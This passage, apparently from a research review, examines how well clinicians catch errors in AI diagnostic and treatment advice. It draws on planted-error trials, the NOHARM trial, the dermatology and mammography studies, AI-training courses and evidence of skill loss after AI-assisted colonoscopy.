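In the CORA study, physicians who were right at first kept their answer about 65% of the time when CORA was wrong, but that figure is based on only 48 decisions. Any study that relies on a good tool's naturally occurring mistakes will have few errors to analyze. Suppose a tool is wrong in 20 of 200 cases and clinicians catch 12 of those errors. The catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 81%, so clinicians' checking could be a weak safeguard or a fairly strong one. Researchers can get more cases by deliberately planting errors in the AI advice.

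### A trial with planted errors

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025 in which they planted errors in ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes the design, and the trial was later published in *NEJM AI*. All 44 participating physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

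Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could use ordinary diagnostic resources and choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the physicians, chosen at random, were given error-free recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases.

Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice. The main score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The graders also recorded whether each participant's top diagnosis was correct.

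| Measure | Correct advice in all six cases | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The intervals are from the preprint. The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, so they don't match the raw gaps of 11.6 and 14.4 points.

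These gaps probably understate how much a wrong recommendation affects a physician who reads it. Three of the six recommendations in the flawed group were sound. If the scores weight all six cases equally, and both groups did equally well on the sound ones, the whole gap comes from the other three. The flawed group would then have scored about 62% on those three (2 × 73.3 − 84.9), and the same calculation gives about 62% for the top diagnosis. Only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician, so some physicians in the flawed group never saw the errors.

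A figure of 62% would mean that most physicians still reached the right diagnosis in the cases with errors, but it would not measure how often they caught the errors. Some may have been right without opening the advice, and others may have rejected it but chosen a different wrong diagnosis.

### Being misled and losing good help

The preprint attributes the lower scores to automation bias. But the comparison group received correct advice, which may have helped it do better than physicians working alone. The gap between the groups could therefore reflect both the harm of wrong advice and the benefit of correct advice.

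Separating these effects would require a group without AI advice, which the trial did not have. The table compares the estimated 62% for the cases with errors with three assumed scores for unaided physicians, to show how much the conclusion depends on the missing score.

| Supposed unaided score | Loss from being misled | Loss of good help |
|---|---|---|
| 84.9% | 23.2 points | 0 |
| 74% | 12.3 points | 10.9 points |
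| 61.7% | 0 | 23.2 points |

In the top row, correct advice doesn't help and the whole gap is harm from wrong advice. In the bottom row, physicians given wrong advice do as well as they would have alone. The trial's results fit every row equally well. The middle row uses 74%, the median score of unaided physicians in an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). That trial used a similar marking scheme but different physicians and conditions, so the figure is only an illustration.

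The calculation also assumes that each planted error affected only the case that contained it. But a physician who spots an error in one case may distrust correct advice in the next, and part of the gap would then come from that distrust.

Despite this gap in the design, the trial shows that physicians with AI training did not fully make up for bad advice. If they had recognised every error and found the right answer by other means, the two groups would have scored about the same. The trial can't show whether they would have done better without ChatGPT.

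Another experiment did include clinicians working alone, and found that wrong advice lowered their accuracy. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians chose the correct treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw inaccurate AI predictions. The confidence intervals were wide (47% to 75% and 36% to 65%), but the study reports the drop as statistically significant. The AI gave predictions instead of a written answer with sources, so the 12-point drop can't replace the comparison missing from the Qazi trial. It still makes it less likely that wrong advice lowers accuracy only because clinicians go without the help of correct advice.

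Including an unaided group can also reveal effects that acceptance rates miss. Suppose a doctor would normally give 4 units of a drug, the AI wrongly suggests 10, and the doctor gives 8. This would count as a rejection, even though the advice doubled the dose. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared critical care physicians who saw AI advice with physicians who saw none. The researchers placed every possible treatment plan on a two-dimensional grid and sorted the plans into those that the AI mentioned, those next to them on the grid, and all others.

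### Trials of average benefit

Most trials with an unaided group have tested whether access to an LLM raises physicians' average score. In Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial, 50 physicians worked through up to six vignettes, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who did not have it.

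A second trial by Goh's group, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), tested decisions about treatment and further care. Among 92 physicians tested on five cases, those with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it averaged 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points. The physicians with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case and wrote longer answers. After the researchers adjusted for answer length, the difference in scores fell to 3.7 points.

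The marking scheme did not deduct points for wrong answers, so a physician who copied a good suggestion and a dangerous one scored as well as a physician who copied only the good one. The researchers therefore also rated the answers for possible harm. Access to GPT-4 improved the average answer, but the share of responses with the potential for severe harm was almost the same, at 7.7% with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it.

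Both trials used a model that is now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about the benefit of a current tool. Their designs still matter because later studies have largely followed them.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, January 2026) reviews studies like these. Three trials measured time and together showed no overall difference. Clinicians with an LLM took 0.4 minutes longer, with an interval from 4.2 minutes shorter to 5.0 minutes longer. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians with AI did not always outperform it. LLMs improved the quality of medical documentation, but factual error rates stayed at about 26% to 36%.

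The error rate in finished work does not show what share of the model's errors clinicians caught. If 30% of finished documents contain an error, the model may have made errors in 30% of its drafts and clinicians caught none, or it may have made errors in 60% and clinicians corrected half of those drafts. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and recommend that future trials prioritize measures of safety and error.

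### The NOHARM trial

The randomised part of NOHARM comes closer to measuring harm, because it deducts points for dangerous recommendations. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) started with real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They edited the details to protect patients' identities and selected 100 cases in ten specialties. At least three physicians then rated thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on a scale from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means that omitting the action could harm the patient, and a rating of 3 or less means that the action itself could cause harm.

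The trial took place in April 2026, and a later version of the paper reports it. The participants were 101 US physicians in general fields, mainly internal, family and emergency medicine. Each wrote a management plan for six cases, two under each of three conditions:

- **Conventional resources.** Physicians could search the internet and use reference works, but not AI tools.
- **AI-assisted.** They had a chat window with GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the researchers' tests at the time.
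- **Any resource.** They could use the chat window, commercial medical AI products or anything else.

There were 606 plans, 202 per condition. An LLM compared each plan with the experts' ratings, and its judgements agreed with physicians' judgements about as closely as physicians agreed with one another (kappa 0.80 versus 0.78).

The score has two parts. Precision is the share of a plan's rated actions that were appropriate, and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan included. Both weight actions by the harm at stake: mild counts 1, moderate 8 and severe 24. The final score, F1, combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

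F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Scores were higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one without it, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*P* < 0.001). But Wu and colleagues describe the gain as small compared with the gap between unaided physicians and the best models.

A higher F1 does not show whether physicians avoided harmful actions or added useful ones. In an invented case, three actions are appropriate, one of severe importance (24) and two of moderate importance (8 each). A physician's plan includes the most important action and one harmful action of moderate severity.

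| Version of the plan | Weight of appropriate actions | Harmful actions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 of 40 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Harmful action removed | 24 of 40 | 0 | 0.75 |
| One missing action added | 32 of 40 | 1 | 0.80 |
| One missing action and another harmful one added | 32 of 40 | 2 | 0.73 |

The bottom plan contains twice as many harmful actions as the original and still scores higher. Wu and colleagues don't report separately how many harmful actions physicians removed or added because of the AI. These changes would be hard to count, because each physician wrote only one plan per case, with no earlier draft for comparison. The trial therefore supports the claim that plans were better overall, but not that physicians filtered out the model's dangerous advice.

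Wu and colleagues examined 222 cases in which a physician had sent GPT-5.4 at least one message, and found that physicians left many of the model's appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If the physicians had added every recommendation, including any bad ones, they would have scored higher than either they or GPT-5.4 did separately. The physicians and the model had therefore missed different things, and ignoring good advice lowered the physicians' scores more than accepting bad advice would have.

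Some of this advice may only appear neglected because of how the plans were scored. The automated judge often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. Physicians made relatively more errors in counselling than the models did, but a busy doctor may see no need to write down that the patient should come back if the fever returns. The conclusion is therefore better supported for tests and drugs than for routine advice to patients.

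Many physicians also made little use of the model. They used it in 222 of the 404 cases (about 55%) in which the chat window was available, and the average exchange had 1.8 messages. Physicians who sent more messages did not score higher. Plans by physicians who used the model scored well above the rest, but this comparison wasn't randomised, and better physicians may have been more willing to use it.

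Besides rejecting wrong advice, clinicians need to notice when an AI answer leaves out something important. In NOHARM's tests of 28 models without physicians, more than 80% of severe errors were omissions.

### Why averages hide missed errors

Trials like Goh's and NOHARM measure the effect of a whole stream of advice, most of it right. Let *r* be the clinicians' accuracy when the advice is right, *w* their accuracy when it is wrong, and *e* the share of advice that is wrong. Their average accuracy with the tool is

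(1 − *e*)*r* + *ew*.

Suppose clinicians are right 74% of the time without advice and 85% of the time with correct advice, and the tool is wrong in 10% of cases. These numbers and the three groups of clinicians in the table are invented.

| Clinicians' response to wrong advice | Accuracy when advice is wrong | Average accuracy with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Do as well as they would alone | 74% | 83.9% |
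| Follow it sometimes | 62% | 82.7% |
| Follow it often | 30% | 79.5% |

On average, all three groups do better with the tool than without it. The group that often follows wrong advice gains 5.5 points, even though its accuracy falls by 44 points when the tool is wrong. A trial that reported only the average would show a benefit for every group and need many participants to distinguish the top two.

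The tool stops improving clinicians' average accuracy when its error rate reaches (*r* − *a*) / (*r* − *w*), where *a* is their accuracy without it. This threshold is 11/23, or 48%, for the group that sometimes follows wrong advice and 11/55, or 20%, for the group that often does. A tool could therefore clearly improve the average decisions of a hospital's doctors even if they rarely catch its mistakes.

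A hospital needs the average to decide whether a tool is worth having. Because some errors do far more harm than others, it also needs *w* to decide how far it can rely on clinicians to stop the worst ones.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Clinicians who miss an error in AI advice may still discover it later, when patients don't respond as the AI predicted. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians, and most of the physicians did not learn from the outcomes they saw.

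The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI had labelled each of 60 fictitious patients as having high or low sensitivity to the drug, but the labels were false because the drug worked equally well in both groups. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

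In the first experiment (105 physicians), 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. In the second (118 physicians), 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect and the correct rating was 0.

| Result | Drug worked: highly sensitive | Drug worked: lowly sensitive | Drug useless: highly sensitive | Drug useless: lowly sensitive |
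|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Average rating of effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the favourable label, and rated the drug about 20 points more effective in those patients. Physicians in the first experiment also rated the AI's reliability at an average of 3.65 out of 5 after seeing all 60 outcomes. Vinas and colleagues dropped this question from the second experiment, so the rating covers 105 of the 223 physicians.

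In the first experiment, the physicians' treatment choices made the false labels look true. They treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled as having high sensitivity and about 17 of the 30 labelled as having low sensitivity. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group and about 14 in the second would recover. A physician who only counted recoveries would conclude that the first group responded better. To find the error, the physician had to compare only the treated patients, who recovered at the same rate in both groups.

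The result is harder to excuse when the drug was useless, because the physicians had plenty of evidence that people got better without it. They left about 19 of the 30 patients with low sensitivity untreated, and around 13 of those would have recovered anyway, but the average rating for that group was still 47. The ratings for highly sensitive patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which was also the recovery rate among treated patients. Some participants may have reported how often treated patients recovered rather than how much difference the drug made.

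That would be a mistake in reasoning about cause and effect, and the AI may have had little to do with it. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, using labels they did not attribute to an AI. Neither experiment gave any physicians labels from another source, so the results can't show that doctors defer more to an AI than to a senior colleague or a printed chart. The physicians' attitudes to AI and their ratings of its reliability also did not predict how often they gave the drug. A hospital that surveyed its doctors' trust in AI might therefore miss those most likely to follow a wrong label.

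The task was far simpler than clinical work. The physicians knew nothing about a patient except the label, had no other source to consult, and weren't told how well the AI had been tested. In practice, a doctor has examined the patient and can read the literature. But feedback is also much slower and less clear than in the experiment. A patient may recover weeks later, for any of several reasons, and a doctor may never see 30 patients with the same disease.

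### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because they tested different situations. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes another experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from an AI. To establish trust, the first 10 suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20% to 46% when it was wrong, depending on their experience.

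| Experiment | Wrong advice | How often | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | Planted | 3 of 6 cases in one group | Physicians with correct advice |
| NOHARM trial | The model's own | Whenever the model erred | Physicians without AI |
| Vinas and colleagues | Planted false labels | Throughout | Patients with the other label |
| CORA study | The model's own | About 13% of decisions | The physician's first answer |
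| Dratsch and colleagues | Planted | 12 of 40, after 10 right | The same readers with right advice |

Researchers who plant errors in AI advice decide how hard the errors are to notice. If a vignette states that the patient is allergic to penicillin and the researchers change the advice to recommend penicillin, most physicians will catch the error. Far fewer will catch it if the researchers leave the drug unchanged but recommend the normal dose for a patient with mildly impaired kidneys. Both errors have serious consequences, but the catch rate in a trial could be high or low depending on how many of each kind the researchers include.

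Clinicians probably find a model's own errors harder to catch than obvious ones planted by researchers. Models tend to make mistakes when the evidence is confusing or the case resembles a more common disease, and physicians also make mistakes in those cases. A planted error may contradict the rest of the answer, which was written to support the original conclusion, whereas a model usually gives consistent reasoning for its own mistake. Experiments with crude planted errors would therefore overestimate how often clinicians catch errors in routine use.

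The frequency of errors also affects how carefully participants read. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on decision support for medical emergencies, used a simulated system that was right 75% of the time, a rate chosen so that participants would not stop trusting it. The researchers told them that it could occasionally make mistakes, but not how often. A clinician who sees an error in every fourth case has good reason to become suspicious. If a tool is wrong only once in forty cases, its users get long runs of correct answers, more like the 10 correct suggestions that opened the mammography experiment, and may be less alert when an error comes.

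Asking clinicians to answer before they see the advice gives researchers a baseline for each decision. In the CORA study, researchers used this baseline to count how often physicians abandoned a right answer. Answering first may also change clinicians' behaviour, because people who have committed to an answer can be more reluctant to give it up. Participants in the Qazi trial could read ChatGPT's diagnosis before forming their own, so there is no way to tell which of them would have been right without it.

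*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026) used the answer-first method with real patients at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan, received an LLM's comments and could then revise the plan. They changed their prescriptions for more than half the patients. Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes rated the revised plans higher, but physicians who examined the same patients at the clinics saw little or no improvement. Most of the experiments above rely on graders who judge written answers, so they may also have measured how good a plan looks on paper.

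The difficulty of the cases limits how much advice can help or harm. If physicians would get 95% of cases right alone, correct advice can add at most 5 points, while wrong advice can remove up to 95. If they would get only 20% right, correct advice can add up to 80 points and wrong advice can remove at most 20, so a trial may find a large benefit and little harm even if physicians accept every error. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials have used static text vignettes, whereas in a consultation the physician is still gathering facts when the advice arrives. A wrong suggestion at that stage can affect which questions the physician asks, and the fact that would have exposed the error may never come up.

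The choice of comparison can reverse a study's apparent conclusion. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, not all of them medical. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. But they did slightly worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

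Researchers can measure what clinicians add as a check on a tool only by comparing clinicians who use it with the tool alone. The results so far are poor. In Goh's second trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so the physicians made little difference on average. In the CORA study, a physician who copied every AI answer would have beaten the average participant. But these comparisons favour the AI, because someone had already collected the relevant facts and written them down. With a real patient, the clinician may know something the AI was not told, such as that the patient stopped taking the tablets a month ago.

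## What training and experience add

When a hospital says its staff are trained to use AI, it may mean that they know the clinical subject, have taken a course on how LLMs fail, or have practised checking answers against sources. These affect different terms in the safeguard formula. Clinical expertise mainly raises *k*, the chance that a clinician recognises an error unaided. Knowing how AI fails should raise *c*, the chance that the clinician checks the sources, and practice in checking should raise *d*, the chance that the check exposes the error.

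With the formula's invented starting numbers, 4.1% of answers become undetected errors. Raising *k* from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers that to 2.5%. Raising *c* by 0.2 instead lowers it to 3.5%, and raising *d* by 0.2 lowers it to 3.8%. Expertise would help most, but it takes years to acquire, whereas a hospital can run a course in a few days.

### Experience with the clinical subject

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that experience only partly protects radiologists from wrong suggestions. Its 27 readers rated the images on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. The table shows how both groups responded to wrong advice.

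| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | Scans rated unremarkable: no AI | Scans rated unremarkable: AI false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The three groups of radiologists scored within three points of one another when the suggestion was right, but the most and least experienced were 26 points apart when it was wrong. A hospital that compared junior and senior doctors using a tool that is usually right would therefore see little difference, and might conclude that juniors can supervise the tool just as well.

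Dratsch and colleagues compared mammograms that had correct AI suggestions with ones that had incorrect suggestions, so the falls in accuracy don't measure how the same readers would have done without AI. The aneurysm experiment did include unaided readings, and false alarms didn't sway its very experienced readers. But each percentage in that experiment comes from 30 readings, which implies only three readers per group.

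AI can also mislead professional readers by failing to flag a cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included more AI errors than a screening service would see.

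Clinicians can classify a finding correctly and still make the wrong decision about it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology residents on breast images accompanied by wrong estimates of risk. In 19.4% of the cases where the residents chose the correct BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. A hospital that tested only how well its doctors classify images would miss the management errors that follow a correct classification.

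### The Columbia study

A much larger study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tested members of the public, medical students and primary care physicians, and reached a more reassuring conclusion about physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the work on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

The researchers ran the experiments online between March and September 2024. Each participant judged 12 photographs of skin. The 623 members of the public only had to decide whether a mark was a melanoma or a harmless mole. The 153 physicians and 320 medical students had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses from the photograph alone, without the patient's age or history.

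An image-recognition model diagnosed each photograph. It was right for 10 of the 12 images that each member of the public saw, and for an average of 9.5 of the 12 that each physician saw. Some participants saw only the diagnosis and the model's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the first model's diagnosis and asked it to explain why the model had reached it, so the explanations supported the diagnosis whether it was right or wrong.

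Fluent explanations strongly affected the public. When the AI was right, the public's accuracy rose by 13.4 points with written explanations and by 8.6 with the diagnosis alone. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 points with written explanations and by 14.6 without any explanation. Physicians' accuracy rose by about 21 points overall with AI, and wrong diagnoses barely lowered it, whatever explanation came with them. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

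The lead author, Orson Xu, thinks this happens because clinicians check an explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while non-experts use it to form one, Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

This account is plausible, but the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. The average physician saw about 2.5 wrong AI diagnoses and, at that rate, would initially have been right in only about 0.3 of those cases. A physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have accepted bad advice with no change in accuracy. The result therefore shows that wrong advice barely lowered physicians' scores, not that they recognised it as wrong. Members of the public started at 69.7% on a question with two options, so they had many more right answers that wrong advice could change.

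The comparison with students avoids the difference in tasks, but one of its measures has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they were wrong on every image that the AI got wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would miss all 2.5 of those images about 74% of the time (0.885^2.5). The label therefore covers both people who followed the AI and people who didn't know the answer. After statistical adjustment, the share labelled deferential was about 7 percentage points higher among students than physicians, and some of that difference could reflect weaker knowledge of dermatology rather than greater trust in the AI.

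Physicians were also more likely to be labelled deferential if they saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own. With written explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher among those who saw the AI's diagnosis first. But final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders.

### How both results can hold

Both studies found that less experienced people are easier to mislead. They differ on how much experience protects clinicians, and much of that difference may come from how accurate each group was without bad advice. Dratsch's radiologists were working in their own specialty and rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. They had also seen 10 correct suggestions in a row before the first wrong one. Xu's physicians were generalists who could seldom name the disease from a photograph, so bad advice could hardly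 make their answers worse.

Clinicians who use an AI answer tool face both situations. A cardiologist who asks about a heart drug is like the radiologists, whose knowledge can help them spot an error but who can also be swayed by a confident wrong answer. An emergency physician who asks about a rare skin disease is more like Xu's physicians. If the tool is wrong, the physician may not have known the right answer beforehand, but the patient still gets the wrong treatment. Steady accuracy among clinicians who know little about a question is therefore poor evidence that they catch the tool's errors.

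The Columbia study has one encouraging result that doesn't depend on the low scores in the same way. Without AI, physicians' confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.08), but with written explanations the correlation was 0.49. Physicians who know when they are unsure can look something up or ask a colleague, although they could do neither in the experiment.

### Courses on how AI fails

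A team in Pakistan ran the best-known trials of a course on using AI, which physicians took before being tested. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), a trial registration that appears to describe the team's first trial, sets out a plan for at least 10 hours of training in using ChatGPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating output. LUMS, the Lahore university where members of the team work, reports that physicians completed 20 hours, including lessons on recognising AI errors.

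Doctors who write better prompts get better answers, perhaps by remembering to mention the patient's kidney function, and learning to evaluate output should help them reject more of the bad answers that remain. A 20-hour course could spend most of its time on either skill, and you couldn't tell from a rise in diagnostic scores which part had worked.

In the trial, 58 physicians trained to use LLMs diagnosed written cases. Those who could use GPT-4o had a mean diagnostic reasoning score of 71%, compared with 43% for those who had only conventional online resources. The preprint, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, lists 60 participants and dates of December 2024 to May 2025.

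The 28-point gain is far larger than the 2 points Goh and colleagues found among American physicians, most of whom received no such course as part of the trial. This comparison doesn't show that training made the difference. Physicians without AI scored 74% in the American trial and 43% in the Pakistani one, so the Pakistani physicians had more than twice as much room to improve. The two trials also used different versions of GPT-4. Because everyone in the Pakistani trial took the course, that trial measured the effect of AI access on trained physicians and can't isolate the effect of the training.

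The main score also doesn't count how often physicians rejected wrong advice. The same team's planted-error trial comes closer to measuring this. In that trial, physicians with 20 hours of training still reasoned less well when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this trial had no untrained group either. Untrained physicians might have done just as badly, or much worse, so the trial shows that physicians were still vulnerable after the course, but not whether the course helped.

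To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, then give each group both right and wrong advice. The invented figures below show why they would need to report the results for right and wrong advice separately. The last column assumes that the tool is wrong in 10% of cases.

| Group | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
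| No course | 80% | 50% | 77.0% |
| Course that improves prompts and use | 85% | 50% | 81.5% |
| Course that improves error-catching | 80% | 65% | 78.5% |
| Course that makes doctors suspicious of everything | 72% | 65% | 71.3% |

Clinicians who take the course on prompts catch no more errors than before, even though it looks like the best safety training when judged by the average alone. Those who take the course that makes them generally suspicious catch as many errors as those who take the good course, but they lose more by rejecting good advice than they gain by catching errors.

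Lessons about AI may not be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. If doctors accept bad advice from people about as readily as from machines, part of the problem is how they handle advice in general, which an hour of teaching on how LLMs work won't change.

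Dratsch has suggested teaching users how a system reasons and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America, but his experiment tested neither idea. Teaching how an LLM reasons is difficult because its stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer. Teaching its typical failures is easier and may be more useful. A pharmacist who knows that AI tools often cite real papers for claims that don't appear in them has a reason to look for the relevant passage after confirming that the link works.

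### Practice with wrong answers

Medical schools have begun to combine lectures with exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students who had not yet started on the wards. They heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. A teacher could also use such an application to plant errors in the chatbot's answers and show students afterwards which ones they had missed.

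When clinicians are trained on AI errors, the explanation afterwards probably matters as much as the errors themselves. In Vinas and colleagues' experiments, physicians saw each patient's outcome immediately, but most did not learn from this alone that the AI's labels were false.

An exercise in checking sources could use the task from the CORA study, in which physicians judged whether each cited passage supported the answer. A teacher would collect cited passages, including some that establish the claim and others that only cover the same subject. Students would rate each passage, then learn the correct rating and which words in the passage justify it. The teacher should score both missed errors and false alarms.

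If wrong answers are more common in the exercise than in practice, a larger share of a student's flags will be false alarms in practice. Suppose a student learns to flag 80% of wrong answers and also flags 10% of right ones. If half of the answers in the exercise are wrong, about 89% of the student's flags are correct. If the student then uses a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, only about 30% of the flags are correct, even though the student's skill hasn't changed. After enough false alarms, a busy doctor may stop checking. Teachers could prepare students for this by starting with frequent errors, so that students have errors to learn from, and later making them as rare as they are in practice.

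### Whether skills fade

Even clinicians who can catch errors now might lose that ability by relying on AI. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors examine the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* that doctors working without this software found fewer adenomas after it had become part of their routine than they had before it was introduced.

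*Augmentation or erosion?* is a retrospective study of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI at four centres in Poland. It compares colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced the AI software with those from the three months after.

| Colonoscopies without AI | Number | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI became routine | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
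| After AI became routine | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, 39 more than they did. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

Endoscopists were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the season or the centres' workload may have affected detection. A comparison group of endoscopists who never received the software would have helped rule these out. Three months is also too short to tell whether a decline would continue, level off or reverse.

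If the fall was real, it could have come from reduced attention rather than lost skill. Endoscopists used to seeing a box around each growth may search less actively when the boxes are gone, even though they would still recognise an adenoma if they looked straight at it. This habit might disappear after a few weeks without the software, whereas lost skill would require retraining. A study could distinguish the two by testing whether endoscopists recognise adenomas in still images, then testing them again after a period without AI.

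*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review with a last literature search in August 2026, found direct evidence of skill loss only in this study. Its only author chose the studies by judgement, so the review could have missed others.

The loss also has to be weighed against the software's benefit. In two randomised trials that the review describes, the software raised the detection rate by 14.4 points (from 40.4% to 54.8%) and 8.8 points (from 20.3% to 29.1%). If a clinic had the Polish loss and the larger gain, it would find more adenomas overall as long as it used the software in more than about 29% of colonoscopies. With the smaller gain, the threshold would be about 41%. This is only a rough guide, because the three studies had different patients and starting rates.

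None of these figures measures whether endoscopists still notice the adenomas that the software misses while it is running, which is what the clinician's check depends on. The figures apply even less directly to AI answer tools, because spotting a growth on a moving image is a different skill from remembering a dose or judging whether a trial supports a claim, and doctors may lose the first without losing the others.

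Some loss of skill could be acceptable if tools improve fast enough. Suppose that, in the safeguard formula's starting case, *k* falls from 0.5 to 0.3 as doctors come to rely on the tool. If the tool still gets 10% of answers wrong, undetected errors rise from 4.1% to 5.7%. If its error rate has halved to 5%, undetected errors fall to 2.9%, and patients are safer even though doctors have become worse at catching errors. But the doctors would be less prepared if the tool became unavailable or an update made it worse.

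### Doctors who learn with AI from the start

Trainees who consult AI on every case might never acquire a skill that an experienced doctor could lose and perhaps recover. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) raise this concern in *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, a review of 53 studies. Emergency doctors have to list possible diagnoses, put the life-threatening ones first and revise the list as the patient's condition changes. Fan and colleagues argue that these abilities may weaken if trainees use LLMs as a source of ready-made answers, but they do not measure this risk.

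The same review makes a good case for using AI in training. A junior doctor may go a year without seeing a particular poisoning or a difficult airway, and an LLM can supply practice cases at any hour. It can also help turn a supervisor's hurried remarks into usable feedback. Whether AI helps or harms a trainee's learning may depend on whether the trainee has to propose a diagnosis or the AI provides one.

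Trainees who learn medicine from AI may also learn its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study in which experts reviewed GPT-4's descriptions of how 184 diseases typically present. They judged 56.0% good enough for teaching, 28.3% partly deficient and 15.8% inadequate. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may do better. But a student who learns about a disease from a faulty description has no way to notice when an AI tool later repeats the fault, and will probably take the repetition as confirmation that the description is right.

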